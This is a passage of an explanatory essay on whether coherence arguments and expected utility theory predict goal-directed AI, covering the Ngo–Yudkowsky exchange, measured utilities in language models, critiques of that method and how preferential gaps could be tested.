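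In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted the twitching example but rejected Shah's conclusion. The commenter who summarised Shah's argument called it technically sound but incomplete. Grace and the commenter both thought that coherence is still connected to pursuing goals. If they are right, the connection is a tendency that depends on which inconsistent agents change and how, and the representation theorem doesn't establish it.

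### Ngo and Yudkowsky on prediction

In a 2021 exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether expected utility theory has produced any successful predictions. Ngo accepted that the theory might be deep, but expected a deep theory to have surprising applications that people could check. He thought it would be strange if a theory with such strong implications for future AI could explain nothing new about existing agents.

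Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions seem trivial because people had already noticed what it predicts. It predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which sounds like common sense, but which evolution explains and most other theories of the mind would not have required. He also regarded the Apollo programme as evidence, since brains that evolved on the savanna could plan a trip to the Moon.

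Ngo worried that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already knew, and he considered new predictions the most reliable protection against this. When Yudkowsky asked what new prediction probability theory had made, Ngo mentioned applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that algorithms based on expected utility, such as rules for when to stop searching, should then count in expected utility theory's favour too, though he considered this an easy victory. Such algorithms would show that the mathematics is useful, for example in deciding when to sell a house, but not that AI systems will come to follow it.

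He did make one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to decide how to use limited resources. Researchers might test this prediction, but it had not yet been confirmed.

A commenter later suggested a test in biology. Bacteria can convert some chemicals into others and back again, which uses energy. If they don't waste resources, it should be possible to give each chemical a value so that cells suppress any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. An exception would suggest that the reaction has an unnoticed function. If biologists looked for one and found none, the exception would count against the theory. This would test whether evolution produces efficient cells, so a positive result would support Yudkowsky's broader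 claim only indirectly.

### The preferences of language models

By 2025 researchers could test part of Yudkowsky's prediction on language models. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, varying the order of each pair. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, allowing for some random variation. Such utilities fitted the answers of larger and more capable models better. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1%. The value these models gave to a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes.

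Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. In those for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, one life in Japan appeared to be worth about ten in the United States. Later in 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that measured preferences like these depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. They found small changes in the format of a survey could shift a model's answers considerably. The apparent ranking of lives largely disappeared when the model could give a neutral answer instead of being forced to choose.

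Yudkowsky would have expected the first result, but it has another possible explanation. Language models learn from text by people, whose stated preferences are fairly consistent, and a larger model may reproduce those preferences more accurately. The models were also answering questions about imaginary outcomes, and their answers are weak evidence about whether they would lose anything in a series of real trades, or notice if they did.

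The format matters particularly for completeness, because a model that must choose one of two outcomes cannot report a preferential gap. A neutral answer does not settle the matter either, since it could mean exact indifference. Researchers could tell the two apart with small improvements, as with the musician's $100. In the pattern Thornley describes, the model would reliably choose A+ over A, but would choose at random between A and B and between A+ and B. If it also reliably chose B+ over B, random variation in the utilities could not explain the pattern, because variation small enough to allow both reliable choices would be too small to hide the advantage of A+ over B.
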